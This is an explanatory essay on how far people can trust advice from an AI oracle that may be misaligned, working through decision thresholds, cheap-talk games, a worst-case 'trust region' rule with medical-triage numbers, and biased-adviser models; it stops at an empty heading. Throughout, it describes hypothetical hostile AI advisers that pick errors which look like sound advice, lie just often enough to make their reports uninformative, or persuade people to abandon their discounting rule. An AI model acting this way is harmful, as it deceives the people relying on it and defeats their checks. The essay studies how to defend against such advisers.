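# How far to trust superhuman advice from an AI that may be misaligned

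## The choice facing someone advised by an AI that may be hostile

In the literature on AI safety, an oracle is an AI that affects the world only by answering questions, leaving people to decide what to do with the answers. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Oracles are appealing because a machine far more capable than any person could suggest a cure or a military strategy while humans kept the power to act. But the oracle affects the world through whoever acts on its answers, and a person carrying out a clever plan they only half understand may do harm that the oracle could never have done alone.

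The principal is the person or body that receives the advice and decides whether to act on it. The source is the adviser, usually an oracle, though a human consultant or an informer poses the same problem. The principal cannot see the source's aims and can only put a probability on them. The alignment probability, α, is the principal's probability that the source reports truthfully and in the principal's interest. Both conditions matter, because an oracle could give a correct recipe for a useful chemical and leave out that making it will poison the river. *Dreams of Friendliness*, an essay on the oracle idea, raises this worry by questioning whether the machine cares about the consequences of its answers as the questioner does.

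Discounting advice means acting on it less strongly than if one knew the adviser was truthful. The adviser's value is the advised person's expected payoff with the adviser minus their expected payoff without it. Even a brilliant adviser can have zero value, because information that will not change the decision has no value (Stanford's *Value-of-Information*).

### Random errors and chosen errors

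An unreliable adviser's mistakes are unrelated to how much harm they do. A forecaster who is wrong one day in ten is wrong as often on days when the weather matters as on days when it doesn't. A misaligned adviser chooses its errors. In the worst case it is hostile, meaning that it tries to make the outcome as bad as possible for the person it advises. A hostile adviser can be right about every minor question and lie only once, when the most depends on its advice.

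A hostile AI will also pick errors that look like good advice. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes training chess oracles that secretly want their player to lose. The player would stop listening to an oracle that suggested blatantly bad moves, so it has to find moves that seem sound and fail several turns later. In the paper's engineering example, a hostile oracle suggests changes to a bridge that appear to improve it but hide a flaw. So how good a plan looks counts for less than usual. Miller and colleagues note that when the player can only estimate how good a suggestion is, the advice is likely to be either much better or much worse than it looks.

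The principal usually cannot tell which kind of fault they face. In *Robust Trust*, the economists Dworczak and Smolin (2026) note that users of an opaque system may not know whether a recommendation is noisy, biased or actively harmful. They therefore plan for the hostile case, and their model supplies the worst-case rule for how far to believe a doubtful adviser. They do not predict malice, but they cannot rule out any particular output from a misaligned system.

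### The simplest rule

Suppose the adviser proposes a plan. It gains G if the adviser is aligned and loses L if it is not, and doing nothing yields zero. Following the plan then has an expected payoff of

αG − (1 − α)L,

which is above zero exactly when α exceeds L/(G+L).

If the possible gain G is 10 and the possible loss L is 90, the threshold is 90/100, or 0.9. A principal who is 85% sure the adviser is friendly should still refuse, because the plan's expected value is 8.5 − 13.5 = −5. If the gain is 90 and the loss is 10, the threshold falls to 0.1. A principal who thinks it 85% likely that the adviser is an enemy should then go ahead, because the expected value is 13.5 − 8.5 = 5. How much suspicion should rule out following the advice therefore depends on the stakes.

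The same rule applies to trust between people. The sociologist James Coleman gave it in odds form in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, a lecture of the early 1980s. He said a person should place trust, as they would a bet, if the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing exceeds the ratio of the loss to the gain. Doctors use the rule too. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives the probability of disease above which to treat as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit to the sick and H the net harm to the healthy. This equals L/(G+L), with B as the gain and H as the loss. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives an example from each end of the scale. A clinician may treat suspected malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but wants near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a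 suspicious lung lesion.

The potential loss, L, is hard to estimate when the adviser is an AI. One of Coleman's cases is a London banker who had minutes to decide whether to advance £200,000 to a Norwegian shipowner on the strength of a phone call. The banker did not know whether the man would repay, but he knew he could lose at most £200,000 on the loan. An oracle's plan has no such limit, and a hostile oracle can choose the most harmful plan that still looks good. Suppose that a good plan gains 90, that a failed plan of a certain kind loses 10 on average, and that the worst plan the principal could not tell apart from the good ones loses 900. The threshold for trusting an adviser that merely errs is then 10/100, or 0.1. For one that may be hostile, it is 900/990, or about 0.91, because L is now the largest loss that a plan looking like this one could cause. The principal may have no good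 estimate of that loss.

### Doors, and having little to lose

Miller and colleagues describe a game in which the loss does have a limit. A prize is behind one of N doors, and the player may open only one. The oracle knows which door has the prize, but the player doesn't. A hostile oracle will name an empty door, so a player who follows the oracle's advice wins with probability α, the probability that the oracle is friendly. A random guess wins with probability 1/N. The advice is therefore worth following if α exceeds 1/N, so with a hundred doors, a 2% chance that the oracle is friendly is enough.

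The threshold formula applies here too, with a blind guess as the "do nothing" option. Following a friendly oracle gains 1 − 1/N over guessing and following a hostile one loses 1/N, so the threshold L/(G+L) is 1/N. The game also lets us measure the difference between error and malice. Suppose there are ten doors and α is 0.05, so a blind guess has a 10% chance of finding the prize. Following an unreliable adviser that knows the answer 5% of the time and otherwise names a door at random raises that chance to 14.5%. Following a hostile adviser that names the right door 5% of the time and otherwise deliberately names a wrong one lowers it to 5%.

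The result depends on how little the player has at stake. Without advice they would almost certainly lose anyway, so an enemy can take almost nothing from them. Miller and colleagues make the same point about a chess player in a nearly hopeless position, who would probably use the oracle's moves even while believing it hostile. People with poor prospects should therefore be more willing to follow such advice than people who are already likely to succeed. As an invented example, suppose a hostile oracle makes defeat certain. A player who would win 2% of the time alone and 90% of the time with a friendly oracle should follow the advice if α is above 2/90, a little over 2%. A player who would win 95% of the time alone and 99% with a friendly oracle should follow it only if α is above about 96%.

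The 0.1 threshold in the example with 90 to gain and 10 to lose applies to the probability that the adviser is aligned *given that it made this recommendation*, which can be much lower than the principal's initial α. Suppose an investor is weighing offers that pay 90 if sound and lose 10 if not, and one offer in ten is sound. Accepting every offer breaks even. An aligned adviser approves the sound offers and rejects the rest, while a hostile one does the opposite. At α = 0.4, following the advice earns an average of 3.6 per offer from the sound offers and loses 5.4 from the unsound ones, for a net loss of 1.8. The investor breaks even at α = 0.5, not 0.1. Because nine offers in ten are unsound, a hostile adviser recommends accepting nine times as often as an aligned one, so a recommendation to accept is evidence that the adviser is hostile.

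Dworczak and Smolin prove in general that a principal who must accept or reject a proposal, and who has no private information, cannot guarantee any gain from an adviser that is less than 50% likely to be aligned. The threshold can be as low as 1/N in some problems where the world can be in many different states, as with the doors. Such low thresholds apply when the adviser picks one answer out of many that the principal could hardly have found alone.

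### Why free advice cannot hurt an ideal reasoner

The classical argument for listening to an adviser who may be hostile is that listening is harmless, because one can always ignore the advice. The statistician I. J. Good gave a proof in 1967. *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth's philosophical critique of the proof, illustrates it with a race between two horses that are equally likely to win. A winning bet pays $1 and a losing one costs $2, so a bet on either horse loses 50 cents on average and it is better not to bet. But one horse wins three times in four in rain, and the other wins three times in four in sunshine. Someone who first reads a free, accurate weather report can back the favoured horse and make 25 cents on average.

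The general result compares two quantities. Choosing now gives the payoff of the single act that is best on average. Choosing after the news gives the average, over everything one might learn, of the payoff of the act that is best in each case:

Σ p(E) · max EU(act given E) ≥ max EU(act),

where the sum runs over the possible pieces of news E, p(E) is the probability of each, and EU is expected utility. Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, explains the inequality by counting plans. Without a forecast one can take an umbrella or leave it. With a forecast there are four plans: take it if the forecast is rain and leave it otherwise, do the reverse, take it regardless, or leave it regardless. The two old plans are still there. Extra evidence only lengthens the list.

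The argument still holds if the adviser may be lying, provided the principal is clear about what they have learned. Neth points out that when a stranger at the racetrack offers a tip, the listener learns only that the stranger said it, and the stranger may be lying or clueless. An ideal reasoner would weigh "the oracle recommends this plan" by how often aligned and hostile oracles would each recommend it, and would sometimes ignore the recommendation. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends Good's result to evidence that shifts one's degrees of belief without making anything certain.

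Two conditions have to hold, and an oracle makes both harder to meet. One is that reading the advice must not worsen the reader's judgement. Good's proof needs the reader to be certain of updating correctly, and Neth argues that nobody should be certain of that. He cites the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who remarked that learning something might, for psychological reasons, alter a person's whole system of beliefs. Once the reader gives some probability to updating badly, maximising expected utility can require them to refuse free information. If α is 0.8, following the earlier plan, with 10 to gain and 90 to lose, loses 10 on average. An ideal reader would read the advice, reject it and end up at zero. A reader with a 5% chance of being talked into the plan loses 0.5 on average by reading, and would do better not to open the message. When α is below the threshold, reading offers no gain to offset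 this risk. Miller and colleagues concede that their chess exercises would not prepare anyone for an oracle able to make its controllers act against their own interests.

Someone advised by the AI must also be able to stick to a decision to discount its advice. A minister may decide on Monday to give the oracle's forecasts half weight and still understand why on Friday, yet sign a plan that her staff built on the raw forecast because there was no time to redo it. She fails to follow through even though her beliefs are sound. Ye therefore restricts the principle to "the resolute", people certain to follow whichever plan looked best before the evidence came in.

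Calling information "free" also assumes that asking for it changes nothing except what the principal knows. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* collects cases where this assumption fails, such as a plot summary that spoils a crime novel. With an adviser, it is more likely to fail because a rival finds out that the principal is consulting an oracle and changes course. Miller and colleagues propose training their chess opponents without any exposure to oracles, partly to avoid this complication.

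### An adviser known to be an enemy

The analysis is simple at α = 0. Economists call messages cheap talk when they cost nothing to send and the receiver cannot verify them. *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) explains why such messages carry no information when the two sides' preferences are perfectly opposed. If the receiver could gain by responding to a message, the response would leave the sender worse off, so the sender would have sent something else. The result is a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the sender's messages are unrelated to the facts and the receiver ignores them.

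Doing the opposite of what a hostile adviser says doesn't work, because the adviser can adapt. Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors, and an enemy who knows which one names a door to the player. If the player always opens the other door, the enemy starts naming the prize door. If the player then switches to obeying, the enemy goes back to lying. The only stable outcome is that the enemy names doors at random and the player guesses. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of lecture slides, states the general result that every equilibrium in a zero-sum game is uninformative, and that informative equilibria can exist only where sender and receiver have some interest in common.

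An oracle known to be hostile is worth nothing to the principal, and can do no damage if the principal ignores it. It has power when the principal is unsure whether it is hostile. As Miller and colleagues note, a hostile oracle can say anything an aligned one can, so it gets whatever trust the principal gives to oracles of its kind. This problem doesn't arise when the principal can check that the advice is correct without trusting the source. In one of their examples, the oracle suggests inputs to a mathematical function and the player can easily compute the output, so a hostile oracle can do no more than waste a little of the player's time.

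### What doubt costs

Between open enmity and full trust, the principal gets some of what the adviser could offer. In the simplest model the value of the adviser is α(G+L) − L, or zero if that is negative, because the principal then declines. The two plans used earlier give these figures:

| α | Value: 10 to gain, 90 to lose | Value: 90 to gain, 10 to lose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 9 | 89 |
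| 0.95 | 5 | 85 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Each percentage point added to the chance that the adviser is hostile lowers the value in either column by one unit. For the risky plan, one unit is a tenth of what the adviser could offer, so a 5% chance of hostility removes half the value and a 10% chance removes all of it. The same loss is a small share of the other plan's value. These figures assume that the principal knows L, which a hostile adviser would have good reason to disguise.

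Real decisions are seldom all-or-nothing. A government can buy some of the vaccine doses an oracle recommends, or move one division when advised to move five, so it can discount the advice partially. It then has to judge how large the discount should be, given α and the stakes, and how much of the adviser's value the discount would remove. Even a small discount may destroy most of the advice's value if that value depended on acting boldly.

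## A worst-case rule for how far to believe the adviser

Dworczak and Smolin work out exactly how much a decision-maker should discount doubtful advice if they want the best payoff they can guarantee whatever a misaligned adviser does. In their medical triage example, a doctor has examined a patient and must decide whether to treat. An AI that has read the patient's scans tells her the patient is 98% likely to be ill, and she thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI is misaligned.

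### What each side knows

In the model, the world is in one of N states (for the doctor, "ill" and "well"), and the principal starts with a probability for each. The adviser sees some evidence, forms a belief, meaning a probability for each state, and sends a message in the same form, such as "98% ill". The principal also has private information, such as the doctor's own examination. Given the true state, her evidence and the AI's are independent, so a patient who misleads one of them is no more likely to mislead the other.

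With probability α the adviser is aligned and reports its belief as it stands. Otherwise it can send any message at all. In the worst case it knows how the principal responds to each message, but it never sees their private information. The principal needs a rule that gives an action for every combination of message and private information. Dworczak and Smolin score each rule by

α × (average payoff if the adviser is truthful) + (1 − α) × (lowest average payoff that any way of lying could cause),

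and the best rule is the one with the highest score. The score adapts the Hurwicz criterion, a 1951 proposal for weighing the best and worst cases of a decision, with the probability of alignment as the weight. It is pessimistic only about the misaligned adviser. The principal uses ordinary probabilities for the state of the world and trusts their own evidence completely.

The doctor has some protection because the AI doesn't know what she found in her examination, so it cannot fit its lie to her findings. Dworczak and Smolin note that, in their model, telling the adviser what the principal knows is never the principal's best choice. Fudenberg and Liang's *Friend or Foe* (2026) instead studies how much information to allow an AI of unknown alignment when the AI makes the decisions itself.

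### Trusting the middle, clipping the ends

The central theorem is that every optimal rule amounts to choosing a trust region, the set of reported beliefs that the principal treats as if the adviser were certainly truthful. The principal combines a report inside the region with their own evidence. If a report falls outside, they first replace it with a belief on the region's edge. In a problem with two states, the region is an interval around the starting probability. With an interval from 0.24 to 0.76, the doctor treats a report of 0.60 as 0.60, a report of 0.98 as 0.76 and a report of 0.03 as 0.24.

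The proof rests on the fact that a hostile adviser can send any message, so it can trigger any response the principal is ever willing to make. The harm it can cause therefore depends only on the menu of possible responses, not on which message leads to which response. This leaves the principal free to match messages to responses in whatever way works best with an honest adviser, which means answering each report with the response on the menu that loses least if the report is true. The principal then only has to decide how long the menu should be. A longer menu gets more out of an honest adviser but gives a hostile one more ways to do damage.

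"Loses least" has a precise meaning. Let U(m) be the payoff the principal expects when m is the correct belief and they act on it. If they act on another belief m′ instead, they lose

D(m, m′) = U(m) − (payoff from acting on m′ when m is correct).

Mathematicians call this the Bregman distance between the two beliefs. The principal replaces an untrusted report with the trusted belief closest to it. A hostile adviser picks the trusted belief farthest from what it knows to be true. That belief always lies on the edge of the trusted region, so an adviser trying to do the most harm never tells a moderate lie, and the principal can safely take moderate reports at face value.

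Dworczak and Smolin prove that with more than two states, the region can always be chosen to be a single connected piece, but it may have dents. Trusting the reports in a dent can let a hostile adviser tell a lie that does more harm than the honest reports there do good.

### The doctor's numbers

In the symmetric version of the triage example, the patient is equally likely to be ill or well, and the doctor's payoff is the chance that she makes the right choice. Her examination alone is equally likely to leave her with any probability of illness from 0 to 1, which makes her right 75% of the time. The AI's evidence has the same spread. If she knew the AI was honest, the two sources together would make her right 83.3% of the time, so the AI's full value is 8.3 percentage points. If she believed every report and the AI was hostile, she would be right only 25% of the time.

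In this example U(m) = 1 − m(1 − m), and the distance D(m, m′) is the square of the gap between the two beliefs. The lower edge of the trust region, l, has to balance the reports that reach it. An honest AI sends a report below l when its belief really is below l. A hostile AI sends one when it believes the patient is probably ill, that is, when its belief is above ½. The doctor should treat all these reports as l if l is the average of the true beliefs behind them, which gives

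α · l²/2 = (1 − α)(3/8 − l/2).

The solution is

l = [√((1 − α)(1 + 2α)) − (1 − α)] / (2α),

and by symmetry the upper edge is 1 − l. The shares of the AI's full value then follow by arithmetic. With d = ½ − l, half the width of the region, the doctor can guarantee 12(d² − (4/3)αd³) of it. If the AI turns out to be aligned, she keeps 1 − 8l³. If she ignores the rule and believes every report, she guarantees only 1 − 7(1 − α).

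| α | Trust region | Guaranteed share of the AI's value | Share kept if the AI proves aligned | Guaranteed share if she believes every report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.45–0.55 | 3% | 28% | −180% |
| 0.75 | 0.36–0.64 | 20% | 63% | −75% |
| 0.90 | 0.24–0.76 | 56% | 89% | 30% |
| 0.95 | 0.17–0.83 | 75% | 96% | 65% |
| 0.99 | 0.08–0.92 | 94% | over 99% | 93% |

A negative share means that the doctor would do better with no AI. Her share is negative if she believes every report and α is below 6/7, or about 0.86. The rule never gives her a negative share, because she can always shrink the region to a point and ignore the AI.

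Clipping helps most in the middle of the table. At α = 0.9 it nearly doubles what the doctor can guarantee. At 0.99 it adds about one percentage point, so someone that confident in the AI would lose little by skipping the rule. Advice has some value in this problem once α exceeds ½, but just above ½ the guaranteed share is small, as in the first row. It is roughly ¾(2α − 1)² there, which grows very slowly.

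The guaranteed share is an average over two outcomes. At α = 0.9, the doctor who follows the rule is right 82.4% of the time if the AI is honest and about 55% of the time if it is hostile, for a weighted average of 79.7%. Clipping more than doubles her accuracy against a hostile AI, from 25% to about 55%, but this is still well below the 75% she would get alone.

### Why the loss falls on extreme reports

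In the triage example, the value of an honest report grows with the square of its distance from ½. A report of 0.60 barely changes what the doctor does, while a report of 0.98 is worth 23 times as much to her. At α = 0.9, slightly under half of an honest AI's reports fall outside the trust region, but those reports account for 86% of the AI's value.

Clipping them loses much less than 86%, because a clipped report still shifts the doctor's belief a lot. The loss on each report is the square of its distance from the edge. A report of 0.80, just past the edge at 0.76, loses under 2% of its value, while a report of 0.98 loses about 21%. Across all honest reports, clipping loses 11% of the AI's value.

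The doctor's choices show the same trade-off. Given a report m, she should treat the patient if her own examination puts the probability of illness above 1 − m. If she takes a report of 0.98 at face value, she overrules the AI only when her examination puts that probability below 2%. If she clips the report to 0.76, she overrules the AI whenever her examination puts it below 24%. Clipping lets her overrule the AI in more cases when it reports near certainty, which is when a lie would do the most damage. Experimenters have found that people are reluctant to adopt extreme beliefs, and Dworczak and Smolin offer their result as one reason this reluctance could be sensible.

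People would consult a superhuman oracle mainly for answers that are both confident and surprising, so the rule discounts the advice they want most. The size of the discount depends on how often an honest oracle would be certain. If the doctor's AI always knows whether the patient is ill, an honest version reports only 0 or 1, and by the same arithmetic the edges of the region are 1 − α and α. At α = 0.9, she treats this AI's "certainly ill" as a 0.90 probability of illness, but she would treat the same report from the less informed AI as 0.76. The less informed AI is seldom nearly certain when honest, so hostile versions make up a larger share of its extreme reports.

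Even so, the doctor cannot become more than 90% sure on the all-knowing AI's word alone. Her accuracy is 75% without the AI and would be 100% with an honest one. The rule guarantees her 91%, which is 16 of the 25 percentage points an honest AI would add, or 64%.

The region need not be symmetric. Dworczak and Smolin show that it shifts away from the beliefs at which the principal's choice is most sensitive. Suppose the doctor is mainly deciding whether to send a probably healthy patient home, so small differences between low probabilities of illness matter a lot. She should then clip "almost certainly well" sooner and follow "almost certainly ill" further than a doctor whose choice is equally sensitive everywhere, even though she gives the AI the same chance of being aligned in both directions.

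### Why the doctor does not need to bind herself

Dworczak and Smolin show that, in their model, the doctor gains nothing by committing to clipping in advance, because she has no reason to abandon the rule once she sees the message. For example, if she decides in the morning to treat any report above 0.76 as 0.76, she has no reason to change the rule in the afternoon, even if she sees a well-argued 0.98 and wants to believe it.

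The argument treats the problem as a game between the principal and the hostile adviser. Dworczak and Smolin find a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing its own, and in which the adviser's lies make the clipped belief correct. If the doctor knew how a hostile AI lies in this equilibrium and updated by Bayes's rule, she would take reports from inside the region literally, because only an honest AI sends them. Both kinds of AI send reports from outside, in proportions that put the average truth behind each report on the edge of the region, so she would arrive at the edge every time she received one.

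They construct such a lying strategy for problems with two states. Under this strategy, in the triage example with α = 0.9, a report of 0.80 comes from a hostile AI about 5% of the time and a report of 0.98 about 36% of the time. When a hostile AI reports 0.98, its actual estimate of the chance of illness is about 0.37. The doctor should therefore weigh 0.98 at 64% and 0.37 at 36%, which gives 0.76. Such an extreme report more than triples her initial 10% probability that the AI is hostile.

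The result also shows that the rule does as well as a principal could with perfect knowledge of the hostile adviser's worst-case strategy. We can check a proposed rule by finding one damaging way of lying against which the rule is the best response to every report, without comparing the rule with every alternative. The general proof that such a rule and way of lying exist assumes finitely many possible reports and private signals. The triage example has infinitely many, so it has its own construction.

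This is only limited comfort to the minister in the previous section, because the theorem applies to someone who works out the right belief each time a message arrives, and her office had no time to do that. Dworczak and Smolin recommend fixing in advance a rule that maps the AI's outputs to actions, instead of judging trust case by case. A written rule saves the calculation, so it is useful even to someone who would willingly follow the calculation's answer.

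### How a hostile adviser jams the signal

If α is low enough, the best trust region is a single point and the adviser is useless. Dworczak and Smolin find the threshold for α by working out when a hostile adviser can jam the signal, meaning that it can lie in such a way that the principal learns nothing from any message.

Suppose a laboratory has twenty compounds, one of which cures a disease, and each is equally likely to be the right one. An oracle knows which it is. An honest oracle names the right compound, and a hostile one names one of the other nineteen at random. If the probability α that the oracle is honest is 1/20, it names the right compound 5% of the time and each wrong compound 5% of the time, since the remaining 95% is split evenly among nineteen. The laboratory therefore learns nothing from the answer, because the oracle is equally likely to name any compound, whichever one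 works.

If α is only 2%, a hostile oracle that always lied would reveal information, because the named compound would be less likely than the others to work. To keep the laboratory ignorant, it has to tell the truth about 3% of the time. If α is 10%, it cannot keep the laboratory ignorant. Even if it always lies, the named compound has a 10% chance of working, against 4.7% for each of the others. With N equally likely states and a fully informed adviser, a hostile adviser can make the advice uninformative only if α is at most 1/N, as in the earlier game with doors.

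When there are only two states, the threshold for α, the probability that the adviser is honest, is ½. If honest and hostile advisers are equally likely, a hostile one can make every message uninformative by always saying the opposite of the truth. If α is below ½, it can do the same by lying just often enough, so the principal cannot guarantee any gain from the advice.

No adviser can jam the signal when α is above ½, however many states there are. An honest adviser's reports are informative because their frequencies differ from state to state. To jam the signal, a hostile adviser has to produce the same differences in reverse, multiplied by α/(1 − α) to account for how likely each type of adviser is. This multiplier is above 1 whenever α is above ½, and is 1.5 when α is 0.6. But the hostile adviser works from the same evidence as the honest one, and lying can blur or reverse the differences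 in that evidence, not make them larger overall. An adviser that is more likely than not to be aligned therefore always has some value, provided that every piece of information is useful to the principal.

Where the line falls between 1/N and ½ depends on what the adviser can find out. If it has K possible findings and none of them is a blend of the others, the line is 1/K. An adviser who can only report whether a barometer is rising or falling has two findings, so α must exceed ½ even if the weather could turn out in a hundred ways. Dworczak and Smolin also give an example in which the line is ½ for any number of states. In it, the adviser's beliefs are spread evenly in every direction around a central point, so a hostile adviser can always answer with the mirror image of the truth. An oracle that knows a great deal may therefore still need a lot of trust.

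A low threshold doesn't guarantee much value either. If the laboratory can run only one test, the oracle at α = 10% raises its chance of success from 5% to 10%. An honest oracle would raise it to 100%, so the laboratory can count on only about a twentieth of that gain.

### Decisions with only two answers

Many strategic choices are yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to launch a missile or approve a merger. For a principal who has two actions and no private information, the optimal rule is either to trust every report or to ignore the adviser altogether, depending on which side of the threshold α is on. If α is exactly at the threshold, both are equally good.

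The threshold is max(L, G)/(L + G). G is the average gain from saying yes over all the cases the adviser might find, counting a case as zero if saying no is better. L is the average loss from saying yes over the same cases, counting a case as zero if saying yes is better. Both therefore depend on how often each kind of case comes up. In the simple rule for following a plan, L/(G + L), G and L were instead the gain and loss from one plan that had already been proposed.

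The formula follows from comparing three policies. Always saying no earns 0, and always saying yes earns G − L. Following the adviser earns αG − (1 − α)L in the worst case, because a hostile adviser says yes exactly when the answer should be no. Following the adviser beats always saying no if α exceeds L/(L + G), and it beats always saying yes if α exceeds G/(L + G). It is the best of the three only if both conditions hold, so the threshold is the larger fraction, which is never below ½.

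The previous section's investor, who gains 90 on one offer in ten and loses 10 on the rest, had a threshold of 0.5 because G and L are both 9. If three offers in ten are sound, G is 27 and L is 7, so the threshold rises to 0.79. An investor who thinks the adviser 75% likely to be aligned should therefore ignore it and accept everything. If one offer in a hundred is sound, G is 0.9 and L is 9.9, so the threshold is 0.92. Below that, the investor should refuse everything. The adviser needs far more trust to be worth consulting when one answer is clearly the better default than when the two are close.

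There is no middle setting because partial trust only mixes obeying and ignoring. If the principal obeys half the time at random, the payoff is halfway between the two, so one of them is always at least as good. The triage doctor also has only two actions, treat or don't treat, yet her trust region widens gradually as α rises. This is because her own examination leaves some patients close to the line, so each small change in how far she believes the AI changes the decision for a few more of them. Without independent evidence like hers, a principal who needs a yes-or-no answer can't discount the advice by degrees and has to either obey or ignore it.

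### What the guarantee takes for granted

The rule needs a figure for α. A principal who is unsure of it can use their average estimate, because the payoff of any given rule is linear in α. But the estimate can be wrong. Suppose the doctor puts α at 0.95 when the right figure is 0.75. She will use the wide region, from 0.17 to 0.83, and her worst-case result is −9% of the AI's value, where the correct region would have guaranteed 20%. If she instead uses the region for 0.75 when α is 0.95, she is guaranteed 54% when she could have been guaranteed 75%. Both mistakes lower her guarantee, but only overconfidence can leave her worse off than if she had no AI. A principal who can say only that α lies between 0.75 and 0.95, and who wants a guarantee over the whole range, should use 0.75.

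The principal also has to know how well informed the adviser is, which may be harder to judge than α for a superhuman oracle. At α = 0.9, the trust region runs from 0.10 to 0.90 if the AI always knows the answer, but only from 0.24 to 0.76 if its evidence is as uneven as the doctor's. A doctor who mistakes the less informed AI for an all-knowing one guarantees 46% of that AI's value instead of 56%. The rule also fails if an aligned AI is overconfident, because the model assumes every truthful report is well calibrated.

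The model also assumes that the principal knows every possible state and how good each action would be in each one, which limits its use for strategic advice more severely. A report assigns probabilities to those states. An oracle that proposes a military plan nobody had thought of falls outside the model, because the principal does not know how good the plan would be in any state.

The guarantee covers a single decision. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) shows how repeated advice can make matters worse for a reader who never questions it. In its model, an agent learns by watching the results of an expert's choices and assumes that the expert always chooses well. If the expert makes occasional mistakes, the agent still reaches the truth, but more slowly. Above an error rate that depends on the problem, the agent ends up "confidently wrong", and its losses grow in proportion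 to the number of decisions.

Many principals may also consult the same adviser. If a thousand doctors use one AI, its misalignment affects all of them together. At α = 0.9, accuracy averages 79.7%, but there is a one-in-ten chance that it falls to 55% in every hospital. A health ministry that wants to avoid a widespread disaster should set a narrower region than the formula gives, because the formula accounts only for the average.

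Dworczak and Smolin's principal cannot investigate further after reading the message, but in practice the doctor could order another scan. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models a decision-maker who can spend resources on gathering more information after the advice arrives. The advice then affects both what she believes and what she investigates, so it can improve or worsen her final decision. It may prompt a check that exposes an error, or persuade her that no check is needed. Outside their formal model, Dworczak and Smolin suggest sending reports beyond the edge for more tests, a second reading or human sign-off. This would be a heavy burden, since at α = 0.9 a little over half of all reports in the triage example, honest and hostile together, would need this treatment.

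Finally, in the model a message is only a number, and the reader always applies the rule correctly, however persuasive the surrounding text. Suppose α is 0.75 and one time in five the doctor forgets the rule and believes the report completely. Her guarantee falls from 20% of the AI's value to about 1% if honest and hostile AIs are equally likely to make her forget. If only a hostile AI can talk her out of the rule, and does so one time in five, the guarantee falls to about −5%.

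## When the adviser is biased rather than hostile

Dworczak and Smolin's doctor prepares for a misaligned AI that wants her to choose wrongly. Many advisers are instead biased, meaning that their aims differ from the principal's without being opposed to them. A fund manager who earns commission would still like his client to do well, and a general who always asks for a bigger army doesn't want to lose the war. Because the adviser and the principal agree on part of what should happen, the adviser has some reason to be honest. How much of the advice the principal can use depends on the size and direction of the bias, and on what the adviser can bring about.

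### An adviser who always wants a little more

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of a biased adviser. In its usual example, which an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture works through, the state t is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1 and could represent the seriousness of a military threat. The adviser knows t and the principal doesn't. The principal chooses a level of spending y and wants it to match the threat, so their loss is (y − t)². The adviser's loss is (y − t − b)². Both want to spend more on a worse threat, but the adviser always wants to spend b more than the principal does. The principal knows b, and the adviser's messages are cheap talk, meaning they affect the losses only by influencing the principal's choice of y.

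Complete honesty cannot last, because if the principal believed every report, the adviser could report t + b and get exactly the spending the adviser wants. Subtracting b from each report wouldn't help, because the adviser would then add 2b.

Coarse messages can survive. Suppose the adviser says only "low" or "high", depending on whether t is below or above a cut-off c. On hearing "low", the principal knows that t is somewhere between 0 and c and spends c/2. On hearing "high", they spend (1 + c)/2. An adviser who sees a threat of exactly c must be indifferent between the two messages, or they would misreport the threats just beside it. Their preferred spending at that point, c + b, must therefore lie halfway between the principal's two choices:

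c + b = ½ [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = ½ − 2b.

If b is 1/20, the cut-off is 0.4. An adviser who sees a threat of 0.35 wants spending of 0.4, but has no message that means "slightly more". Saying "low" leads to spending of 0.2 and saying "high" leads to 0.7, which is further from 0.4, so the adviser tells the truth. Coarse advice is believable because the adviser can only exaggerate a lot or not at all.

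The cut-off is above zero only if b is below 1/4. At 1/4 or above, the adviser favours higher spending so strongly that the principal cannot believe any message, and only the babbling equilibrium remains.

With a smaller bias, the adviser can use more than two messages. The same indifference condition holds at every cut-off, so each interval is 4b wider than the one below it. When b is 1/20, this difference is 1/5, so three intervals have widths w, w + 1/5 and w + 2/5. The widths must add up to 1, so w is 2/15 and the cut-offs are at 2/15 and 7/15. Four intervals would not fit, because their increases over the narrowest interval would alone add up to 6/5.

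Sobel and Crawford show that the adviser in effect always reports only which interval the state lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in Sobel and Crawford's proof that such equilibria exist, and supplied a corrected one. Three messages is the maximum, but lecture slides from Columbia University give the theorem that an equilibrium also exists for every smaller number, so the same two people might settle on two messages, or on none that mean anything.

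When this adviser sends the lowest message, the principal can narrow the threat to a range covering 2/15 of the scale. After the highest message, the range still covers more than half the scale. A principal should therefore take a hawkish general almost literally when he says the threat is small, and treat his alarms as vague. If the adviser may be hostile, the rule from Dworczak and Smolin discounts extreme reports, whether high or low.

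### What a known bias costs

Without advice, the principal spends ½ and loses 1/12 on average. A perfectly honest adviser would reduce this loss to zero. The table shows what share of that improvement remains at different levels of bias, assuming the two sides use as many messages as they can.

| Bias b | Most messages possible | Share of value kept by taking advice | Share kept by letting the adviser decide |
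|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% | over 99% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% | 97% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 63% | 88% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 27% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0% | 25% |

In the last column, the principal promises to do whatever the adviser recommends. The adviser then has no reason to exaggerate and recommends t + b, so the principal loses b² every time. For every bias in the table, this loss is smaller than the loss from hearing the advice and keeping the decision.

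Committing in advance did not help the doctor facing a possibly hostile AI, but it does help a principal whose adviser is mildly biased. Such an adviser distorts its advice because it expects the principal to correct it, and a promise to follow the advice removes that reason. The promise is safe only if the principal knows that the bias, b, is small. If b is above about 0.29, the principal would do better to ignore the adviser than to obey.

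### Alignment, accuracy and reach

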